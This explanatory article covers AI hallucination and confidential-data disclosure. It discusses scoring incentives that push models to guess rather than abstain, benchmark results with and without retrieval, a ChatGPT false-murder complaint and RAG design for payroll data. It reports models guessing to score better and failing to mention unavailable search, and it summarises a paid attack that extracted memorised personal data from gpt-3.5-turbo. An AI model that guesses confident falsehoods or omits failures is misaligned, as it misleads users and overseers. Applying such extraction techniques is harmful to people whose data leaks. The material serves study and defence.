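# Grounding, retrieval and output checks as defences against AI fabricating or disclosing confidential facts

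## How an AI system comes to invent or reveal a confidential fact

Large language models are computer programs that write text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Companies, hospitals and public bodies use them to build assistants that answer questions in ordinary language. Some of those questions concern confidential facts, which only some people are allowed to know, such as a salary, a diagnosis, a password or an unannounced plan.

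An assistant asked about a confidential fact can fail in two ways. It can fabricate an answer, stating as fact something it has no basis for (researchers more often call this "hallucination", and sometimes "confabulation"). Or it can disclose a true confidential fact to someone not entitled to it. The same question can lead to either failure, and a remedy for one sometimes makes the other more likely.

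Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant for personnel matters. Tom, who works in sales and manages nobody, asks it what his colleague Maria Lindqvist earns. She earns €58,000. The figure is in the payroll database, which is the company's system of record (its authoritative source) for pay. Maria, her manager and the payroll staff are allowed to see it, but Tom is not.

| The assistant's reply | Where the figure came from | What happened |
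|---|---|---|
| "€58,000", to Maria's manager | Payroll database | True and permitted |
| "€58,000", to Tom | Payroll database | True and not permitted: disclosure |
| "€51,000", to Tom | Nowhere | Invented and false: fabrication |
| "€58,000", to Tom | Nowhere | Invented and right by luck: fabrication, with the effect of a disclosure |
| "I can't answer questions about a colleague's pay", to Tom | No figure given | Abstention |

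A lucky guess counts as fabrication because the assistant had no basis for it, even though it gives Tom Maria's real salary. Lucky guesses need not be rare. If people in Maria's grade earn between €55,000 and €65,000, and the assistant picks a whole number of thousands in that range, it will guess her salary correctly one time in eleven. Tom can't tell a lucky guess from a leak because the two replies are identical. They differ only in provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from, which a bare figure doesn't include.

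Abstention means saying that one does not know or cannot answer. An assistant can decline to give someone's salary without revealing anything, because everyone on the staff has one. Abstaining takes more care with a diagnosis, because an assistant that tells Tom it can't discuss Maria's cancer treatment reveals that she has cancer.

Grounding means requiring an answer to rest on identified sources and not on the model's memory alone. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. The model's context is all the text it has available when it writes an answer, and a context is sufficient if it contains enough information to answer the question. Output checks include a support check, which tests whether the claims in a written answer follow from the sources, and a disclosure filter,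 which tests the answer for confidential content before it goes out.

On Tom's question, a support check that compares answers with the payroll record passes the leaked "€58,000", because the record supports it, and blocks the invented "€51,000". A disclosure filter that looks for Maria's actual salary blocks the first answer and passes the second.

### Why a model guesses

When an AI assistant doesn't have a fact, such as a salary figure, it often guesses instead of saying so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The same four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a revised account with new experiments in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They attribute the guessing partly to how models learn and partly to how developers score them.

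A model first learns through pretraining, in which it adjusts its internal numbers until the probabilities it assigns to text fit a very large collection of writing. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model that has read enough gets them right even in sentences that weren't in its training text. But a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name or job, so a model that never read the date has learned only what dates look like. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

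It is tempting to blame errors in the training text. The researchers prove that error-free text would not be enough, by comparing the job of writing statements with the job of sorting them into valid ones and errors. Call the set of plausible errors E and the set of valid statements V, where "I don't know" counts as valid. Make up a test that is half valid statements and half random errors, and let the language model do the sorting: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then, for any model,

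error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

The last two terms are usually small. For a birthday, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The δ term is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the frequency of those statements in real text, and pretraining tends to reduce it. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must also generate false ones. If a model has learned its statistics properly but has not learned a particular person's birthday, it spreads its probability over 365 dates, so any date it names is almost certainly wrong.

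A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how many facts a model never saw in training. The share of observations that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* connected this idea to language models, and later work extends it to cover questions and abstention. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen once indicates how many others the model never saw.

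The exact bound is slightly lower than that 20%. For N training examples, it subtracts 2/364 for birthdays, a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, and δ. With a hundred million examples, the first two total about two percentage points, so the floor would be roughly 18% minus δ. The researchers also give an algorithm that comes close to the floor, so a much stronger bound isn't possible in this setting.

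The theory uses a simplified setting in which every correct answer is a random draw, and real facts are messier. As it predicts, models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in training data. But models have also been notorious for inventing book and article references. The share of facts seen only once in training explains little of this, since real references are widely repeated. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are just poor at storing lists of titles. They also report that later empirical work by Miao and Kearns largely supports the link between once-seen facts and fabrication.

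Maria's salary is at the far end of this scale, because it never appears in public training text unless someone has published it. The model has learned only what salaries for such jobs tend to be, which is enough for it to make a believable guess.

None of this makes fabrication inevitable, because a model can abstain. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's plain-language summary of the work, makes this point. After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to make it admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way models are scored discourages this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.01, compared with zero for abstaining, so a model scores better on average by guessing.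 The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On the tenth, admitting ignorance might score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

A comparison of two OpenAI models shows that accuracy scores can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so a leaderboard ranked by accuracy would put o4-mini first. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions wrongly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer almost two thirds of them. When told to make its best guess every time, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini, so the guesses it had withheld were about as good as o4-mini's.

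The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for mistakes, and to state the charge in the question. Pick a confidence threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). A model whose chance of being right is p can expect, if it answers,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

and this is greater than zero exactly when p is greater than t. (Multiply through by 1 − t and the condition becomes p − pt > t − pt.) So answering pays only when confidence exceeds the threshold.

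If t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 90% sure has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 and should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives this penalty as 2, but the Nature version correctly gives 3.) The assistant that guesses Maria's salary with one chance in eleven of being right gains 0.09 on average under ordinary accuracy scoring, but loses about 2.6 with t = 0.75. With the same penalty applied to the SimpleQA results, o4-mini averages −2.10 per question and GPT-5-mini averages −0.46, although neither model had been told that errors would be penalised.

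In February 2026 the researchers tested four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) with stated penalties for wrong answers. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have beaten them. The models could respond to a stated penalty, but they badly overrated their chances of being right.

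The same experiment tested a crude safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Judged on accuracy alone, this made Gemini 3 Pro worse, with a fall from 71% to 61%, but its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error carried a one-point penalty. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty.

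The experiment is decent evidence that common benchmarks penalise caution, and it shows which safeguard a developer would have reason to adopt. It is weaker evidence that changing the benchmarks would make models fabricate less, because the study didn't include a model trained under the new rule.

The rule also doesn't penalise disclosing confidential facts. It distinguishes only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and gives every right answer the top mark. An assistant that reads Maria's salary from payroll and tells Tom scores 1. Training a model hard on this rule would usefully teach it to abstain when unsure, but not to withhold a confidential fact it is sure of. Covering disclosure would require a separate penalty for giving true answers to the wrong person, and applying that penalty requires knowing who is asking. Short factual benchmarks like SimpleQA do not include that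 information.

### Real but obscure

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that models tended to fabricate less about invented things than about real but obscure ones. The benchmark mainly tests long conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, but it includes a smaller experiment on when models abstain, with 350 short questions in seven groups of 50. Three groups covered geography, history and science, and asked about details that were either extremely obscure or invented. The other four covered artworks and research papers, with real and invented items kept separate. The real artworks were by lesser-known artists who show in local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations. The researchers made up titles for the invented items and used the same question templates for both kinds, so that only the existence of the item varied.

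The questions covered the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar, and the gallery representing "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte, a work that does not exist. Across both fields, models abstained more often on the invented items and had more trouble with the obscure real ones.

Fan and colleagues hypothesize that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in the training text, an absence a model seems able to detect. On their account, an obscure real item leaves a few traces, enough for the model to treat it as real but too few for it to answer. The model then guesses because a guess has some chance of being right, which is the incentive Kalai and colleagues describe.

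Maria is more like Karmakar's painting than Belmonte's because she exists. The staff directory lists her, perhaps with her job title and grade, and the assistant may be able to read the company's pay bands in a policy document. Everything around the missing number is present and consistent. If Tom had asked about an employee who never existed, the assistant would have been more likely to notice that something was wrong.

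The comparison is limited because Fan and colleagues did not ask about salaries. The size of a painting is recorded somewhere public, where a model might have read it, but Maria's salary is not. A guess about her salary is therefore less likely to be right, and a well-calibrated model should abstain more readily, though this experiment did not test whether models do. Short questions like Tom's drew far more abstentions than long, open-ended tasks did, which is somewhat encouraging. A manager who asked the same assistant to write up pay across the whole department would give it many more places to insert a number.

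Letting a model reason at length before it answers affected different models differently. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more, especially on the obscure items, while the DeepSeek models abstained less. A company that picks a reasoning model hoping it will invent fewer salaries would have to test that particular model.

### A false murder story with true details in it

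A false salary figure can do harm even though the real one stays secret. If Tom hears that Maria earns €51,000 and doesn't know the figure is wrong, he may resent her for it or use it in his own pay negotiation. Maria is badly placed to correct him, since the obvious way to disprove a false salary is to reveal the true one. In general, the person an invented secret concerns can either let the story stand or give up some privacy to rebut it.

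A much worse case involved Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man who is not a public figure and has never been accused of a crime. According to a complaint that noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed on his behalf on 20 March 2025, he asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, in Trondheim in December 2020, had tried to murder a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. It also said the case had shocked the nation.

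All of that was false, but some of the surrounding details were true. Holmen's home town is Trondheim, he has three sons, and noyb describes the age gap between the boys in the story as eerily similar to the real one. A neighbour who read the answer would recognise the family from these details and have good reason to think it concerned the right man. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* quotes Holmen on his fear that people would believe the story: "Some think that there is no smoke without fire".

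The mixture also shows that one sentence can contain both a fabrication and a disclosure. A private man may not want a chatbot to tell strangers how many children he has, even if its other claims about him are wrong. Whether ChatGPT actually disclosed this depends on where it got the number, which nobody outside OpenAI has established. The details might have come from training text or from something Holmen had typed earlier, or they might have been right by chance, since having three sons is not unusual.

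The public evidence is also incomplete. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions*, noyb released a screenshot of the answer but not the whole conversation, in which Holmen had earlier asked about his brother. The organisation says that ChatGPT's memory of previous chats was off at the time and that the false answer could be reproduced from other accounts, but it has published no proof that the answer was reproduced. Journalists at The Decoder could not get the same story from ChatGPT or four other chatbots. Their failure casts little doubt on the screenshot, since the same question can produce different inventions on different days and ChatGPT could search the web by then, but it leaves open how far Holmen's earlier messages shaped the answer.

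noyb bases its legal argument on the GDPR, the European data protection law, which also applies in Norway. The law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. noyb asked the Norwegian regulator, Datatilsynet, to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model to produce accurate results about Holmen, to restrict the processing of his data in the meantime, and to consider a fine. noyb argues that warning users about possible inaccuracies is not enough, and it reads OpenAI's own warning as an admission that the model cannot meet the accuracy requirement.

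Correcting a model is harder than correcting a file. In 2024 noyb complained about a wrong date of birth, a patternless fact like those in Kalai's examples. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. A clerk can correct Maria's salary in a payroll database, but a model's memory has no cell to edit, which is one of the practical arguments for making the model answer from a system of record.

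No regulator has decided the Holmen case. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has taken over as lead authority, and noyb lists the complaint as pending, with the latest log entry dated 30 June 2025. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, confirmed in October 2026 that the complaint was with the Irish regulator. In Jansen's analysis, whether an invented statement about someone is personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. The answer Holmen received, with its dates, ages and prison sentence, appears factual, as would the figure "€51,000".

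### When private-looking text is real

The Holmen case involved invented details, but a chatbot can also reveal real private information by repeating its training text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) describes an attack on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT. For about $200 in fees, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text word for word, including personal information about dozens of people.

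They then measured how much of the private-looking material was genuine. They marked whatever resembled personal information in 15,000 of the model's outputs (phone numbers, email and street addresses, social media accounts, and names with birthdays). They looked up each item in a very large collection of web text, which stood in for OpenAI's unpublished training data. Of all the outputs, 16.9% contained personal information that the model had memorised. Of the outputs with something that looked personal, 85.8% contained real personal information, so dismissing such an output as a hallucination would usually have been wrong.

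Here, "real" means only that the same string appeared in the web text, so the model had copied it rather than composed it. Repeating the string would not disclose a confidential fact if it were an out-of-date address or a phone number that its owner had put online on purpose. The share of copied material may also be an underestimate. In a separate sample of 494 outputs, the researchers found copied text in 150 when they searched the web by hand, but in only 70 when they searched their own collection, so some of the items they failed to match could also have been real.

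These results come from deliberate attacks on one model from 2023, so they do not give the odds that an answer to an ordinary question like Tom's is real. Their warning about testing remains more relevant than the percentages. Before their successful attack, Nasr and colleagues tried a simpler one on the same model, and only 0.02% of the output belonged to passages copied from their web collection. From that result, they might have concluded that training the model to be a polite assistant had also made its memorized text inaccessible, when it had only made the text harder to extract.

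Nobody at Tom's company can tell whether a reply was a leak or an invention just by reading it, and knowing that chatbots are prone to making things up doesn't settle the question. Someone has to compare the figure with payroll, and even a match could be a lucky guess. A leak would also take a different route from the one in the 2023 study, because Maria's salary was never on the public web for a model to memorise. If the assistant has the figure, the company's own software most likely fetched a document containing it and placed it in the context.

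## How retrieval supplies facts, and how far it reduces fabrication

Maria's manager, Erik, asks the same assistant what Maria earns. He is entitled to know, but the model lacks the figure, just as it did when Tom asked. With retrieval-augmented generation, the system looks up the figure when Erik asks. Patrick Lewis and colleagues named the method in 2020, and it is now a common way to connect a language model to a company's documents.

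### From stored documents to an answer

Before Erik types anything, software splits the company's documents into passages, or chunks, of perhaps a few paragraphs each. If a pay letter has Maria's name on the first page and her salary on the second, a cut between them leaves a chunk that contains "€58,000" but no name. Longer chunks keep the two together, but they also include irrelevant text and use up room in the context. Developers often compromise by letting neighbouring chunks overlap.

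An embedding model, which is a separate and usually much smaller program, then turns each chunk into a vector. This is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them or more, arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When Erik asks his question, the same program turns the question into a vector too, and the software measures how close it is to each chunk. A common measure is cosine similarity:

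s(q, d) = v(q) · v(d) / (|v(q)| × |v(d)|)

Here v(q) is the vector of the question and v(d) the vector of a chunk. The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If D is the whole collection of chunks, retrieval is

R(q, D) = the k chunks in D with the highest s(q, d)

and generation is

a = M(R(q, D), q)

where M is the language model and a is its answer. In practice, the software pastes the k chunks into the context with the question, gives each chunk a label, and tells the model to answer from the chunks and cite the labels.

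Suppose the vectors had only two numbers each, and Erik's question came out as (0.8, 0.6). The company's files might then look like this (the numbers are made up):

| Chunk | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's 2025 pay letter: €55,500 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Maria's 2026 pay letter: €58,000 | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
| Pay bands for each grade | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Car park rules | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |

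With k = 2, the model receives both letters, compares their dates and can give Erik Maria's current salary of €58,000, citing the 2026 letter. With k = 1, it receives only the 2025 letter and gives Erik the outdated figure of €55,500, with a genuine citation. The two letters differ only in a date and an amount, so their similarity scores will be close, and the formula gives no extra weight to the letter currently in force.

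Retrieval helps because having the letter in the context makes "€58,000" a very likely continuation. The model also predicts the text of the citation, so unless another program checks it, there is no guarantee that the cited chunk contains the figure beside it.

The formulas also have no term for the person asking, so if Tom types Erik's question and D contains the letter, R fetches the letter for Tom.

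### Which kind of lookup suits a salary

Vector search works well when a question is worded differently from the document. An employee who asks about "carrying over leave" will find a policy headed "Transfer of unused holiday entitlement". It is much less reliable with names and numbers, because an embedding model gives "employee 4471" and "employee 4417" nearly the same vector. Vector search also returns the k nearest chunks however far away they are, unless the developer sets a cut-off. If Maria has no pay letter on file, the nearest chunk may well be from a letter to somebody else.

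Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. "Lindqvist" is rare, so a keyword search finds her letters easily. But it can miss a document that uses "remuneration" where Erik wrote "earn". Many systems run both kinds of search and merge the results.

A direct query to a system of record retrieves a value without searching documents. For example, software can look up the salary of employee 4471 in the payroll database, using the row that is valid today. The database matches the employee number exactly and returns either one value or nothing. This is the best option for exact values such as salaries, account balances and dates of birth. The query can't return last year's figure just because it resembles the question more closely, and software can easily recognise an empty result. The software can also insert the value into the reply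 directly, so the model doesn't have to copy it.

Direct queries can go wrong in their own ways. The query needs Maria's employee number, which is harder to identify if the company has two Marias. "Earn" could mean base salary, salary with bonus, or the reduced salary of someone who works four days a week. If the model picks the wrong field, Erik gets an exact figure from an authoritative source for something he didn't ask about.

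In live web search, the collection D is the public web. The model usually writes its own search terms, reads the results and may search again. This works well for public facts that change, such as a tax threshold or the current version of a medical guideline. It works very poorly for Maria's salary, because a search is likely to turn up average pay for her job title on a salary-comparison site, and the model could then give a wrong number and cite that site as its source.

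This case for the direct query rests on how the methods work. Most published measurements concern web search, where researchers can check the answers.

### What web search did for two models

Search nearly solves the problem when someone wants a single short, published fact. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with web search reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA, far above o4-mini and GPT-5-mini answering from memory. GPT-5-thinking is a stronger model than either, so search does not explain the whole difference. About 3% of the benchmark's own answers are thought to be wrong, which leaves very little room for improvement.

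Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to stay difficult even with search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question asks whether a witness at a mechanic's assault trial may testify that, the night before the crime, the mechanic said he was leaving to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. After the first answer, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model must cite a source for every factual claim.

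In the first three fields, a claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support what the model attributes to it. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the researchers instead count whole answers that install, import or call something nonexistent. To save money, they used 500 of the 950 questions, made up of 100 of the 250 in each of the first three fields and all 200 in programming.

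| Hallucination rate (%) | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by a little under a third for GPT-5.2-thinking. Without search, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate was 11 points lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5-thinking, and turning search on lowered it by nearly 16 more.

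The gains are very uneven, though. Search did not lower GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on law, which went from 33.5% to 35.6%. That rise is small enough to be chance. With at most 1,500 claims in each condition, its standard error is about 1.8 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because claims from the same conversation tend to go wrong together. Opus's rise on programming, from 25.7% to 29.0%, could also be chance. For comparison, changing how long GPT-5.2 reasoned about the legal questions, with search off, moved its rate between 25.7% and 33.5%, and the rate was higher at the middle setting than at the low one.

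Fan and colleagues do not explain why search failed to help on law. One possible reason is that the law questions were marked strictly. The model had to cite exact pages or paragraphs, and a wrong year or page number failed an otherwise correct reference. Web pages that summarise court cases often give the ruling without its page number.

The marking was strict in the other fields too. A claim with three details, one of them unsupported, counted as hallucinated, so a rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of what the model wrote was false. An automated judge did the marking and disagreed with human annotators on about one in eight verdicts about content. A bigger limitation is that only two models have results both with and without search, because the judge could not open the links that Gemini's search returned and the open models had no built-in search.

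*Hallucination-Free?*, an earlier paper by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, tested commercial legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve cases from professional databases. The products hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries. The paper appeared in a journal in 2025, but it tested products from 2024, so its figures are out of date. HalluHard took 200 of its legal questions from that paper but did not test the same products. HalluHard's rates of 33.0% and 35.6% can't show whether commercial tools have improved, because it counts claims where the earlier study counted answers, and its models searched the open web.

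### Real sources that do not support the claim

A misreported reference is harder for readers to catch than an invented one. They can find out that a paper doesn't exist by searching for it, but they have to read a real paper to find out that it doesn't contain the claim attributed to it.

On the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted bad references separately from claims that the cited source did not support. Search cut the rate of bad references from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The share of unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. With search on, nearly all the papers GPT-5.2-thinking cited existed, but more than half of its claims lacked support in them.

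Search reduces errors, but a larger share of those that remain cite a real source. Without search, 84.0% of Opus's research claims failed. Bad references account for at most 38.6 percentage points of that, so at least 45 points, or a bit over half of the failures, cited a real source. With search, 29.6% failed and bad references account for at most 7.0 points, so at least three quarters of the failures cited a real source. Someone who checks only whether a cited page exists will therefore miss most of the errors that remain with search.

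In one example the researchers give, a model claimed that the SimpleQA benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but that paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

Part of the explanation is that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, so the models may have cited papers they had seen only in a search result. Claude also cited encyclopedic pages much more often, while GPT more often went to the papers themselves. Fan and colleagues think this probably accounts for the gap between the two models. If so, GPT-5.2-thinking scored worse partly because it preferred better sources that it couldn't fully read. A company can avoid this problem with its own documents by converting every PDF to text in advance.

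### Newer models and other tests

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 date from late 2025, and their makers have released stronger models since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the error the user had flagged. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were hard and warns against treating the error rates as typical. Because the test compares two models, it can't show how much of the progress came from better use of search.

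Everyday questions produce far fewer errors than HalluHard's. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results for earlier models, puts the share of incorrect claims at 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, 9.6% for the faster gpt-5-main and 12.7% for o3. Answers from gpt-5-thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims and roughly one incorrect claim for every three answers, although only 4.8% of answers contained a major one. GPT-5.2-thinking, which is newer than any model in the chart, had an error rate of 38.2% on HalluHard with search, so the rate depends heavily on the questions. All the models in the chart had browsing enabled, so it doesn't show how browsing affected their error rates.

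Some benchmarks give the model the right document so that it doesn't have to search. The grounding test in Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) does this, and checks whether long answers stick to the documents supplied. Other parts of the suite test short questions answered from memory and questions that require a search tool. Scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Model | Document supplied | Search tool | Memory alone |
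|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 83.8 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.9 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 55.8 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 75.3 | 58.6 |

The columns use different questions, so the difference between GPT-5's scores of 55.8 and 77.7 doesn't measure the benefit of search. Comparisons down a column are safer. Gemini 3 Pro scored 20 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro at using search and 13 points higher from memory, but 5 points lower at sticking to a document it had been given. The margins of error on those two grounding scores are about 2 points each and do not overlap, so the decline is probably more than noise. Upgrading to a newer model may not make a company's assistant more faithful to the personnel files, so the company has to test that separately.

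In these figures from December 2025, no leading model scored much above 74%, even with the document already in its context. A better search engine would not have raised that score, so the figures show a limit on what good retrieval can achieve, though newer models may well do better.

A model can also achieve a low error rate by refusing difficult cases. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a leaderboard on which models summarise supplied articles. It calculates the hallucination rate only over the articles a model successfully summarises, so it also publishes an answer rate, the share of articles the model summarised. A hallucination rate for a workplace assistant is hard to interpret without the answer rate.

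### What still goes wrong

Retrieval can fetch the wrong document, or one that is out of date. Erik's €55,500 from the 2025 letter is an error of this kind. Fan and colleagues define hallucination as a claim without support, and they deliberately treat irrelevant or outdated sources as a separate problem, so a model that accurately reported a withdrawn medical guideline could pass their test. That is a sensible way to study models, but their published rates leave out some errors that would matter to a patient or a manager. Erik's answer is wrong but not fabricated, because the assistant had a basis for it. The remedy is better record-keeping, either by deleting superseded letters from the collection or by storing dates with each chunk and filtering on them.

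A system can also retrieve the right document and misread it. In 2024, Google's AI search summaries told users that the United States had had one Muslim president, Barack Obama. The system had found a scholarly book with a chapter titled "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?" and presented the question as a fact. Personnel files can cause similar errors. A letter may mention, within a few lines, the salary Maria asked for, the one the company offered and the one they agreed on. If chunking splits a table, part of it may lose the heading that shows whether the figures are monthly or annual.

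The model sometimes answers from what it learned in training instead of from the retrieved chunks, because the answer a = M(R(q, D), q) depends on both. If the staff handbook sets a notice period of ten weeks, the model may still write "one month" with the handbook in its context, because it has read thousands of documents that give that period. The FACTS grounding scores presumably include errors like this, but they don't separate them from misreading. The risk is greater for company rules that differ from common practice than for Maria's salary, because the model learned no other figure for her salary to give instead of the one in the letter.

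An error in one turn can carry into the next, because the model receives the conversation so far as part of its context. If q₁ and a₁ are the first question and answer, the second answer is

a₂ = M(R(q₂, D), q₁, a₁, q₂)

and a₁ is there whether or not it was correct. Suppose Erik has been told €55,500 and now asks what Maria would earn after a 4% rise. The assistant does the arithmetic correctly and says €57,720, which is less than she earns already. Erik could end up offering her a pay cut and calling it a rise.

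Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in law, research and medicine. On the research questions, they counted how many of the bad references in a first answer reappeared later. GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning repeated 34 of 166, or about 20%, compared with 12.5% for GPT-5.2-thinking and about 4% for Opus 4.5. All of these models were working without search. Repeated references contribute to the rise but can't explain all of it, at least for Opus. In programming, errors became rarer as the conversation went on, apparently because users moved from "build this" to "fix this function", and a narrower request leaves less room for invention. An assistant that answers personnel questions could reduce the problem by querying payroll again at every turn and not treating its own earlier answers as evidence.

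Finally, the search may not run at all. In a simple test described in the GPT-6 Astra card, the model gets a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI counts how often the model's final message fails to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. An answer written after a failed search can look just like a grounded one, so it is safer for the surrounding software to report the failure than to rely on the model to do so. A search that works but returns too little to answer the question can also lead the model to guess.

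### From public facts to company files

HalluHard's questions are about published law, medicine, science and software. A company has to judge how far the results apply to its personnel files, where retrieval could plausibly work either better or worse.

Retrieval ought to matter more for private facts, since a model can't answer from memory. The company also controls the collection, so it can convert the PDFs, remove old versions and name one database as the authority on pay, which it can't do with the web. And many workplace questions are short requests for a single value, so they are closer to SimpleQA questions than to a three-turn discussion of survival analysis.

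Missed or mistaken documents do less harm in web search than in company files, because the web repeats well-known facts on thousands of pages. A search that misses one page will find another, and a mistaken page stands out against the rest. An employee's current salary may appear in only one letter. If retrieval misses that letter, no other document can supply the figure, and if the letter contains a typing error, the model has learned nothing in training that would make the figure look wrong. Web search engines can also use links between pages to judge which ones people trust, while a folder containing "Pay review FINAL" and "Pay review FINAL v2" has no comparable signal to show which version is reliable.

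The type of task probably matters as much as the type of document. When Erik asks for one salary, a direct query should get it right nearly every time. A two-page review of pay in his department, with trends and explanations, requires a long, detailed, cited answer, and GPT-5.2-thinking and Opus still often failed on such answers, even with search. Scores on the FACTS grounding test are not reassuring, and it is the closest of these benchmarks to the pay review because the model is given a document and has to write a long answer from it.

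The most dependable evidence would come from testing the assistant on the company's own records. Payroll staff could write 200 questions whose answers they know, run them with retrieval on and off, and count the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Even if the assistant made no errors on 200 independent questions, its true error rate could be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions). At 1,000 such questions a month, that would allow up to 15 wrong salaries. The test should also include employees whose pay is missing from the files, because a vector search will still return its k nearest chunks for them.

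## What models do when the source does not contain the answer

The obvious way to stop the assistant from telling Tom what Maria earns is to restrict his search to documents he may read. This excludes her pay letters, but a vector search still returns the k nearest chunks. These might be the pay bands for each grade, Maria's entry in the staff directory and the policy on annual pay reviews. They are all about Maria or pay, but none contains her salary, so if the assistant gives Tom a figure for it, it has invented the figure.

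Access rules therefore keep the model from disclosing the real figure, but it may still make one up. Grounding protects Maria only if the model abstains when its sources don't contain the answer. If it guesses, Tom gets a figure with a citation to the pay policy, which looks better supported than a guess from memory.

The permitted text also makes the guess more accurate. A model with no information about Maria's job might guess any multiple of €1,000 from €30,000 to €90,000, and it would be right one time in 61. With her grade from the directory and the pay band from the policy, its chance rises to one in eleven, as in the earlier example.

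### Relevant text and sufficient text

Search software ranks chunks by how closely they relate to a question, which doesn't establish whether they answer it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, proposed a definition for that second property. Take a question Q and a context C:

C is sufficient for Q if and only if there is an answer A′ that is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C

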